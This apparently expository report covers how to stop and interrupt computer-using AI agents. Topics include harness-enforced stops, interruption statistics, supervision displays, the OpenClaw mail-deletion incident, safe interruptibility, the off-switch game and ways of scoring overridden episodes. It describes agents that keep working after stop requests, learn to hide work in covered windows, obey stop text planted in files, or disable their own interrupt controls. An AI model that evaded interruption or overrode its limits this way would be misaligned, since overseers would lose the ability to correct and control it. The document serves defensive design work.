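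As with any in-flight action, the check that enforces a stop belongs outside the program, beside the code that delivers input. Shell commands also need a check. OpenGCUA gives programs a bash() function for running them, and a check there could refuse the next command after an override. But programs can also start commands through Python's standard tools without calling bash(), so the harness must be able to suspend the whole program. On Linux and macOS, the harness can freeze a program and the processes it has started while it decides whether to resume or end them.

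Checks in the model's own code can stop a program when a person has changed a page or edited a draft, even if the override detector missed it. One of GPT-6 Astra's programs clicked through seven sections of a web page and confirmed after each click that the right section was active. Another compared a draft email with a saved version and clicked "Send" only if the two matched. Such checks depend on information that code can read. A program can't easily tell from a screenshot whether a button is enabled, but it can often find out from the accessibility tree, the structured description of a window that screen readers use.

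A program should also report its progress to the harness after each record. If an override stops it while it is updating the twelfth of 29 sales leads, the reports show that 11 are finished, one needs checking and 17 are untouched. If each report takes 5 milliseconds, reporting adds about 0.15 seconds to the job.

On people's own computers, OpenGCUA keeps a program's variables for the next program to use. A stop should therefore end the program without closing the Python session, if possible. Otherwise, the agent may lose the list of finished leads it needs to resume.

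### How often people interrupt

People tend to watch an agent less closely once they trust it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the share of Claude Code sessions with fully automatic approval of actions rose from roughly 20% among newer users to more than 40% among those with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People who had used Claude Code for about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, where a turn lasts from the user's message until Claude stops working, and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

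Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action before it happens, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. That fits both trends, but the figures do not show how many mistakes people caught or how late they caught them. Many interruptions were not emergencies. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

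The number of actions in a turn also matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that one prompt set off about 5 actions when the user seemed new to the subject of the task and 12 when the user seemed expert. If long-standing users resemble these experts, they interrupt slightly less often per action than beginners do, about once every 133 actions compared with once every 100. The comparison is rough because someone can use Claude Code for months and still be new to a subject.

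Other figures suggest looser supervision too. On Anthropic's public service for developers, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks it examined, but in only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They could reasonably intervene less because Claude needed less help.

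Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, up from less than 25 minutes the previous autumn, and hardly anyone will watch an agent closely for 45 minutes.

### Displays for people who look only now and then

A good display can help people notice mistakes without watching constantly. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small window that stays on top of the user's other work, showing a one-sentence summary of what the agent is doing and a thumbnail of its screen. After each action, a vision model compares the screen before and after and judges whether the action achieved its aim. The window turns yellow after four failures in a row, orange after seven and red after nine, at which point Sidekick also pauses the agent. When the user returns to the agent, Sidekick keeps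 the agent paused while replaying what it did, with an optional spoken summary.

Thirty people tested Sidekick in eight-minute sessions, solving arithmetic problems while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had told the agent to put two wrong scores in each column of 16. Participants lost 12 points for each wrong score, so they had a strong reason to check. Sessions ended with an average of 1.31 errors with Sidekick, 2.51 with an ordinary chat window and 2.32 with a text display that never changed colour. One participant said the unchanging display "made it seem everything was fine".

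Sidekick also produced higher total scores than the text display, but its lead over the chat window was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). Some participants found its many signals distracting.

They did not watch the agent more with Sidekick. In an average session, they switched tasks about 12 times and looked at the agent's work for about 9 seconds each time, so they typically left it unwatched for 30 seconds or more. In 30 seconds, an agent making 0.3 actions a second completes nine actions, and a program making 20 a second completes 600.

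Sidekick's automatic pause is a weak safeguard against an agent pursuing the wrong goal. The vision model compares each result with the user's request or the agent's current subgoal. If the subgoal is to delete emails the user wanted to keep, every deletion may count as a success, and the window would stay green.

*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people will give a background task only a few seconds at a time. It identifies three reasons to return to a task: to set or change its goal ("Delegate"), to use a control ("Adjust") or to see its current state ("Check"). A single stored record of the task supports all three, so the user doesn't have to read back through a conversation. In the prototype, Orvlet, each task appears as a small labelled pill at the edge of the screen and opens into a card with controls.

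Jin and colleagues report no user study, and their examples, such as background music and share prices, involve little risk. But they argue that a familiar control should keep its meaning and position while the rest of the interface adapts, so that someone who rarely looks at it can still use it, and this principle applies directly to stopping an agent. Orvlet's pills fade after three seconds if nothing needs attention. That suits a music player, but a stop button should stay fully visible as long as the agent can delete files or spend money.

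The problem is harder in automated driving because the car has to keep moving while the driver's attention returns to the road. Under UN Regulation 157, a car that asks its driver to take over must normally wait at least ten seconds before beginning a manoeuvre to stop by itself. This is a legal minimum, not a measured response time. An agent making 20 actions a second would complete 200 in those ten seconds. A desktop agent can usually stop first and ask afterwards, so the person has as long as they need to work out what has happened.

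### Why Summer Yue's messages failed

A supervisor who notices a problem still can't stop the agent if the controls are in another room. Summer Yue could message her OpenClaw agent from her phone, but the only control that worked was on her Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that she couldn't stop it until she "killed all the processes on the host".

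Most of the evidence comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots, which both indicate that her messages did not stop the agent. The OECD's figure of hundreds of deleted emails is less certain because it comes from a summary labelled as AI-generated.

The next release suggests why the messages failed. In version 2026.2.24, released shortly afterwards, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that the harness treats as stop commands. Yue had sent both, so the earlier version had probably handled them as ordinary conversation. Another of her messages, "Stop don't do anything" in Willison's transcription, might fail even in the new version, because the harness still requires a stop phrase to be the whole message.

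A longer list of stop phrases helps, but people in a panic will keep writing things that are not on it. Stop phrases also created a security problem because people without authorisation could trigger them, according to OSV's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026), a security advisory from March. This flaw is less serious than an agent that won't stop, but an outsider could have used it to keep interrupting someone's work.

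OpenClaw now has a separate /stop command, which cancels the current run and reports whether it succeeded. With a button for this on her phone, Yue wouldn't have had to run to her Mac or guess which words would stop the agent. Like the notice on the desktop, the button should show "Stopping" until the harness confirms the stop.

### Slowing down before irreversible steps

Better displays and remote controls shorten the human part of the delay but can't eliminate it. Developers therefore also have to limit the permanent harm an agent can do before anyone responds.

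Pacing makes the agent wait before it acts. Someone watching needs 1.5 seconds to intervene, so a three-second wait gives them twice as long as they need. But waiting three seconds before every action would add 50 minutes to a task of 1,000 actions. Most actions don't need the wait. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of actions on its public service appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, waiting only before irreversible actions would add 24 seconds to the same task.

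The right share for a desktop agent may be quite different, since almost half of those actions were software engineering and Claude itself classified them. The harness also has to recognise an irreversible action in time. That is easy if programs must call a special function to send an email, but harder if the agent clicks at a position on the screen. The harness can read the button's label, but a button marked "Continue" may place an order.

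### Delayed commitment

Pacing doesn't help a person who has left the room, but delayed commitment gives them more time to catch mistakes without stopping the agent's work. For example, the harness can hold each outgoing email in an outbox for ten minutes, then send it unless someone has cancelled it. If the agent writes an email every 30 seconds and the person notices a mistake after six minutes, all 12 emails are still in the outbox. With a two-minute delay, the harness would already have sent eight.

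A ten-minute delay on each email holds up the last one by only ten minutes if the agent's actions are independent, whether it writes 12 emails or 200. The delays add up when each step needs the result of the one before. If the agent has to wait for a supplier's reply before it can write the next email, five steps take 50 minutes longer.

Orders on websites are harder to delay, because the harness has to delay the "Submit" click itself. By the time it clicks, the price may have changed or the website may have signed the user out.

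An override also has to hold any emails the agent has queued. Otherwise, a user could take the mouse, see that the agent had stopped, and start correcting the first of 12 emails while the harness sent the other 11 on schedule.

### Previews and undo

A preview lets a person check many actions at once. OpenGCUA asks the model to write a sentence about the purpose of each program, and the harness can show that sentence to the user. Before the program that updated the 29 sales leads, the model wrote that the program would change their statuses and preserve the customers' original details.

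Adding these sentences may slightly reduce performance. When Zhou and colleagues added them, the average task score fell from 62.4 to 61.5 for one model and from 56.7 to 53.3 for another, though differences this small could be chance. The bigger weakness is that the sentence describes the intended action, and the code may do something else.

A list of the actual changes is better evidence, and the harness can sometimes produce one by running the program on a copy of the data. If the person can read all 29 changes in 20 seconds, the preview takes that long plus the trial run, while approving them one at a time, at five seconds each, would take almost two and a half minutes. Approving each change separately would also encourage carelessness. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention.

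A preview works only if the harness waits for the answer. Yue had in effect asked her agent for one, but nothing enforced her request. Waiting is also the main drawback when nobody is there to answer. A job that needs approval at 6:00 pm may not resume until the next morning.

Undo can help someone who doesn't notice a mistake for hours. The harness can save a copy of a file before an agent changes it, and can move unwanted files to the trash instead of deleting them. If each copy takes 50 milliseconds, copying 500 files adds 25 seconds. One of the commands in Yue's screenshot included a comment about trashing old mail. If the agent only moved her messages to the trash, she could probably have restored them.

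Most of the effort of undo comes later, when the person has to work out which changes to reverse and which to keep. They may have edited some of the same files in the meantime, so restoring every old copy could destroy their own work. Undo also can't recall sent mail, so the outbox is still necessary.

### Limits on unattended work

The harness can also limit how much the agent does before a person reviews its work. Limiting the number of changes is safer than relying on a time limit alone, because a program making 20 changes a second can make 12,000 in ten minutes.

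Suppose the agent has to pause after every 50 changes that nobody has reviewed. In a task with 500 changes, it pauses nine times before the end. If the person takes ten minutes to respond each time, the pauses add an hour and a half. With a limit of 250, the agent pauses only once, which adds ten minutes, but a mistake can affect five times as many records before anyone sees it.

A reasonable limit is the number of changes the person would be willing to check and repair by hand. The limit can be higher for changes that the harness can reverse automatically, so an agent that sorts files into folders might work all afternoon without a pause, while one that sends payments might have to stop after the first. The harness should count the changes, since the model could lose an instruction about the limit, as Yue's agent lost her instruction.

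Only a review of the agent's work should reset the count. Mouse movement elsewhere on the desktop shows that someone is at the computer, but they may be writing a chat message and may not have looked at the agent's work for hours.

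## Whether trained agents learn to avoid interruption

The harness can enforce limits and delays regardless of what the model outputs. Developers can also train on records of overrides, which may change what later models output. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many times, and training makes the behaviour that earned higher scores more likely. If an override lowers the score, training may favour behaviour that makes overrides less likely, such as making fewer mistakes or working where nobody is looking.

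Suppose an agent can order paper in a visible window or a covered one. The orders would turn out equally well in either window, but the person, out of caution, stops 20% of those in the visible window and 5% of those in the covered one. If a completed order scores 1 and an interrupted one scores 0, orders average 0.80 in the visible window and 0.95 in the covered one. Training would push the agent towards the covered window, even if it had no goal of avoiding overrides.

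An older argument is that many goals give an agent reason to prevent shutdown, because it can achieve more of them by staying on (Thornley, 2024, *The shutdown problem*). Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, make a version of this argument precise for a trained agent in a new situation. If a set of rewards makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could keep returning to means that shutdown is no longer the best choice. If there are ten such states, each set of rewards that favours shutdown has ten counterparts that favour staying on. These are counts of possible goals, and training may not make all of those goals equally likely.

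### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines when an agent can learn a task without also learning to avoid interruptions. Its example is a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. Ignoring travel time, going outside earns an average of 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only meant to keep it dry and still wants the boxes brought in.

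Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, and not as part of the task. During an interruption, the agent follows a substitute policy, such as standing still (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). The probability that it takes action a after history h is:

θ I(h) π_INT(a|h) + [1 − θ I(h)] π(a|h)

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the substitute policy. I(h) is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the interruption takes effect.

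An agent is safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. The stricter of the paper's two versions requires V*(h) − V_π(h) to approach zero as the history h grows, where V* is the value of the best possible policy from that point on and V_π is the value of the agent's own policy, both without further interruptions. The definition also rules out an agent that learns to seek interruptions.

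Whether an agent qualifies can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q of the value of each action in each situation. After an action, it moves the estimate towards:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The reward is r, the next situation is s′, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The maximum is over all the actions a′ available in s′, regardless of which one the agent takes. Sarsa, a similar method, instead uses the value of the action the agent takes next.

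Suppose an agent can either fill in an order form or email the order to a colleague. Once the form is full, submitting it is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, and a person stops the agent half the time. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and no immediate reward, Q-learning values filling in the form at 0.9 × 10 = 9, while Sarsa averages 9 and 0 to get 4.5. Emailing is never interrupted and leads to a result worth 6, so both methods value it at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. An agent trained with Q-learning therefore still prefers the form, while one trained with Sarsa learns to send the email, which avoids the interruption.

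Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, Safe-Sarsa, updates its estimate with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when a person forces a different one. Once that policy nearly always submits the form, the estimate approaches 9 again. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. This result is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being switched off.

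The proof for Q-learning depends on how the software records the interruption. If it records the forced action, "stop", the estimate for "submit" does not change. If it records that the agent clicked "Submit" and earned nothing, Q-learning also learns to avoid submitting.

### Why the proofs do not cover language models

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in each one. But a desktop can show a practically endless variety of windows and text, and an agent that has sent an email cannot return to the situation before it was sent. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the operator has written a correct reward function. On real desktops, even a reliable signal that a task is complete is rarely available, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous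 Evaluation* (2026).

The training methods differ too. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a set-up in which a language-model agent receives a single reward when the interaction ends. If an override ends the interaction, the agent's entire reward depends on how the developer scores the override. Training adjusts the model's policy directly, without a table of values for each action. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether developers could easily make such policy-search methods safely interruptible.

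Their agents also keep learning while people interrupt them. A deployed language model's weights normally stay fixed, so a user grabbing the mouse has no lasting effect on the model unless the developer later trains it on a record of the interruption.

One of their conditions conflicts with a hard interrupt. To keep the agent exploring, the probability θ starts below 1 and rises towards it, so the agent ignores some interruptions. Under one schedule in the paper, the chance of ignoring an interruption at step t can be as high as 1/log t, or about 14% at step 1,000 and 7% at step one million. Either rate is unacceptable when a person grabs the mouse. Developers can avoid the conflict by letting the agent explore on virtual machines that nobody else is using, and enforcing every override on a real desktop.

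### The off-switch game

Orseau and Armstrong want interruptions to have no effect on what an agent learns. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes an agent that has an incentive to allow interruptions, because each one gives it information about what the person wants.

In their game, an action is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the agent has only a belief about it. The agent can act without asking the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or presses the off switch.

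A perfect human allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). An agent that decides alone has to choose before it learns U, so the best it can get is the larger of E[U] and 0, where E means the expected value. Because max(U, 0) is never below U or 0:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose that submitting a purchase form is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −5 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5. Deferring to a person who never errs is worth 9.0, because the person blocks the bad orders. A person who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time allows 90% of the good orders, which contributes 8.1, and 10% of the bad ones, which subtracts 0.05. Deferring is then worth only 8.05, so the agent does better by bypassing the person.

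| Agent's belief about U | Act at once | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.9, otherwise −5 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 8.05 |
| +10 with probability 0.6, otherwise −5 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the agent is less sure, so it does better by deferring even if the person makes mistakes. In the first row, deferring stops being better once the person is wrong more than about 5% of the time.

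This is the most serious objection to relying on the game for safety, since real people make mistakes and a more capable agent may have good reason to be confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring is sometimes wrong. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. For adults, they suggest that errors are rarer when more is at stake. In their model, the probability that the person allows an action is 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 2, the person blocks 0.7% of the good orders and allows 7.6% of the bad ones. Deferring is then worth about 8.9, again more than acting alone.

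This reply works only if the agent's beliefs are accurate. An agent that is wrongly certain the order is good sees no benefit in a check. Developers can't solve the problem by making the agent as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) describes the result as a fine balance between the agent's uncertainty and the person's irrationality.

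The game also makes the person the agent's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source might disable the switch, gather information from that source, and then decide for itself. They left this problem and multi-step tasks to later work.

On a desktop, a person may touch the mouse for reasons unrelated to the value of the agent's action, as when the woman clicked back into her chat window. An agent that took every touch as evidence of a bad order would usually be wrong.

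Current language models also don't have an explicit belief about U that a developer could inspect or adjust. The off-switch game is therefore better as an argument for building agents that are uncertain about what people want than as a prediction of how today's agents will behave.

### Scoring an overridden episode

Developers typically train computer-using agents to imitate human demonstrations first and then apply reinforcement learning. According to *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), the training signals still mostly reward finishing the task and give little supervision on safety. Much of this training runs on many desktops in parallel, probably with nobody at the mouse, so overrides would appear in the training data mainly when a developer trains on records of real use. The developer then has to decide how to score those overrides.

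Robotics researchers have tried several ways of penalizing interventions. RLIF, a method described in *UniIntervene++* (2026), gives a negative reward when a person begins to intervene. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over the steps just before the intervention, with the largest share on the last step. It also caps the number of penalized interventions per episode so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for success.

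Treating overrides as failures teaches a robot to avoid the movements that made someone step in. This is reasonable if the person sees everything the robot does and intervenes only when something is wrong. Neither condition holds on a shared desktop, where the agent may be working in a covered window and the person may need the mouse for other work. A penalty for overrides then pushes the agent towards covered windows, as described above.

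Dropping the overridden episodes can bias training. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short online post, gives an example, shown here with its values multiplied by six for readability. One method earns 4 points half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 2. Another always earns 3, so it is better. If a person interrupts every attempt that is heading for 0 and the developer deletes those attempts, the first method's remaining attempts all earn 4. Training then favours the worse method, which also leads to more interruptions. Dropping episodes is safe only if the overrides are unrelated to how well the work was going.

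The developer can also use what the person did next as a correction. In *BEE* (2026), the human's movement replaces the robot's. The system records it as the executed action and saves an extra copy in a store of demonstrations. This is close to Orseau and Armstrong's approach, because the record doesn't treat the person's action as a result of the robot's choice. *BEE* also learns from how much the corrections vary. The robot has to stay close to people's version of a movement if they always correct it the same way, and has more freedom if they don't.

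A correction is most useful to a computer-using agent when the person fixes the agent's work, for example by replacing an old delivery address. But a person who takes the mouse may instead answer a private message, which the agent should not learn to imitate. If the person only stops the agent, the only action to imitate is stopping, and an agent trained on many such records might learn to give up early.

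Another approach is to compensate the agent for the interruption. Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* summarises the idea as training the agent as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. In the paper-ordering example, an interrupted order would score 1, so the agent would earn the same with the window visible or covered. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) discusses a family of methods that let rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to make that event more or less likely. The drawback of compensation is that an agent about to send paper to the wrong office would still get full marks if it expected them.

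A developer can reduce this problem by scoring the work separately from the override. A human or automated reviewer would check whether the order was correct up to when the person took control. A wrong address would lower the score whether or not anyone had noticed it, and the override would not affect the score. The agent could learn from the mistake without being rewarded for hiding it, as long as the reviewer can also find mistakes in covered windows.

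A more direct approach is to train the agent not to favor longer or shorter runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports work by Cullen and colleagues, who reduced an agent's reward when it repeatedly chose runs of the same length. In small grid worlds, their agents learned to choose among the lengths almost evenly and still performed nearly as well as possible at each length. A grid world has only a few squares and actions, so this is weak evidence of how an agent with a browser and a company's email account would behave.

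### How current models respond to a request to stop

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShutdownMod* that some recent language models sometimes carry on with a task after an instruction to stop. This does not show that earlier overrides taught them to do so. The tests began when the request to stop arrived, so they could not detect an agent that kept people from making the request, which a badly designed score would encourage.

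Models can also stop when they shouldn't. Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files and database results that the agents had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 such runs, while Claude Fable 5 stopped in one. Training a model to obey every request to stop could therefore let a web page stop it. A physical override avoids this problem if the harness detects mouse movement directly, because text on a web page can't move the mouse.

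Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, compared asking a model to stop with having the harness enforce the stop. When the harness ended the agent's loop as soon as a stop marker appeared, all 120 runs across six models stopped, with no false stops. When the model decided whether to stop, the stop rate was 23%. Most of the models in the study were old by December 2026, and newer ones may respond better to a request. The harness result should not depend on the model's age, because ordinary code ended the loop.

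### Keeping the interrupt out of the agent's reach

A hard interrupt does not need the model's cooperation because it acts on the harness, which carries out the model's requests. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that an operator can also cut a program's connection or revoke its access to an account. For example, Summer Yue's agent could not have deleted mail after losing access to her mailbox, whatever the model wrote next.

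A computer-using agent can operate the software that is supposed to stop it. If it can click anywhere on the desktop, it can click the harness's settings, and if it can run commands, it may be able to shut down the harness's input detector. It could do this without trying to avoid interruption. For example, an agent asked to speed up a slow computer might close a background program it didn't recognise, which could be the one that detects mouse movement.

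Penalising an agent in training for evading shutdown is not enough. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that, on an ordinary scale of rewards, no finite penalty can guarantee that an agent never evades shutdown, because a large enough task reward could outweigh it. The agent must therefore have no permission to change the interrupt. Perez draws the same conclusion for the law, arguing that a stop must rely on controls the agent can't alter, disable or get around.

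Cua Driver, input software for agents, sets its permissions at launch and must be restarted to change them. According to Cua's *Set permissions*, the program that starts the driver chooses which tools, applications and files the agent may use, and the agent can't change these settings through a tool call. Every call goes through the same check before it reaches the desktop, and adding layers of rules can only restrict the agent further. A separate command suspends the whole driver until someone restarts it.

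Cua also states that this protection does not cover other code running under the same user account, and that anyone who can change the driver's launch settings can choose a looser mode. An agent that also has an unrestricted command line under that account may get around the driver's checks. The interrupt should therefore run under a different account, with settings that the agent's account can't change.

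In mid-2026, OpenAI's Codex could not automate terminal applications or itself, because doing so could bypass its security policies, according to OpenAI. It also could not log in as an administrator or approve a security prompt. Otherwise, it might have approved its own request for more access by clicking the button meant for the user. Anthropic lets Claude click in a terminal window but not type there, and leaves the terminal running Claude Code out of the screenshots Claude receives.

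A developer should extend these restrictions to every control that can stop or restart the agent. The agent's tools should refuse to act on the stop panel, the detector's process or the handback button, even through accessibility actions that involve no mouse event. The developer can test this on a spare machine by giving the agent an ordinary task, such as closing every program that uses too much memory, and making the detector use the most memory.
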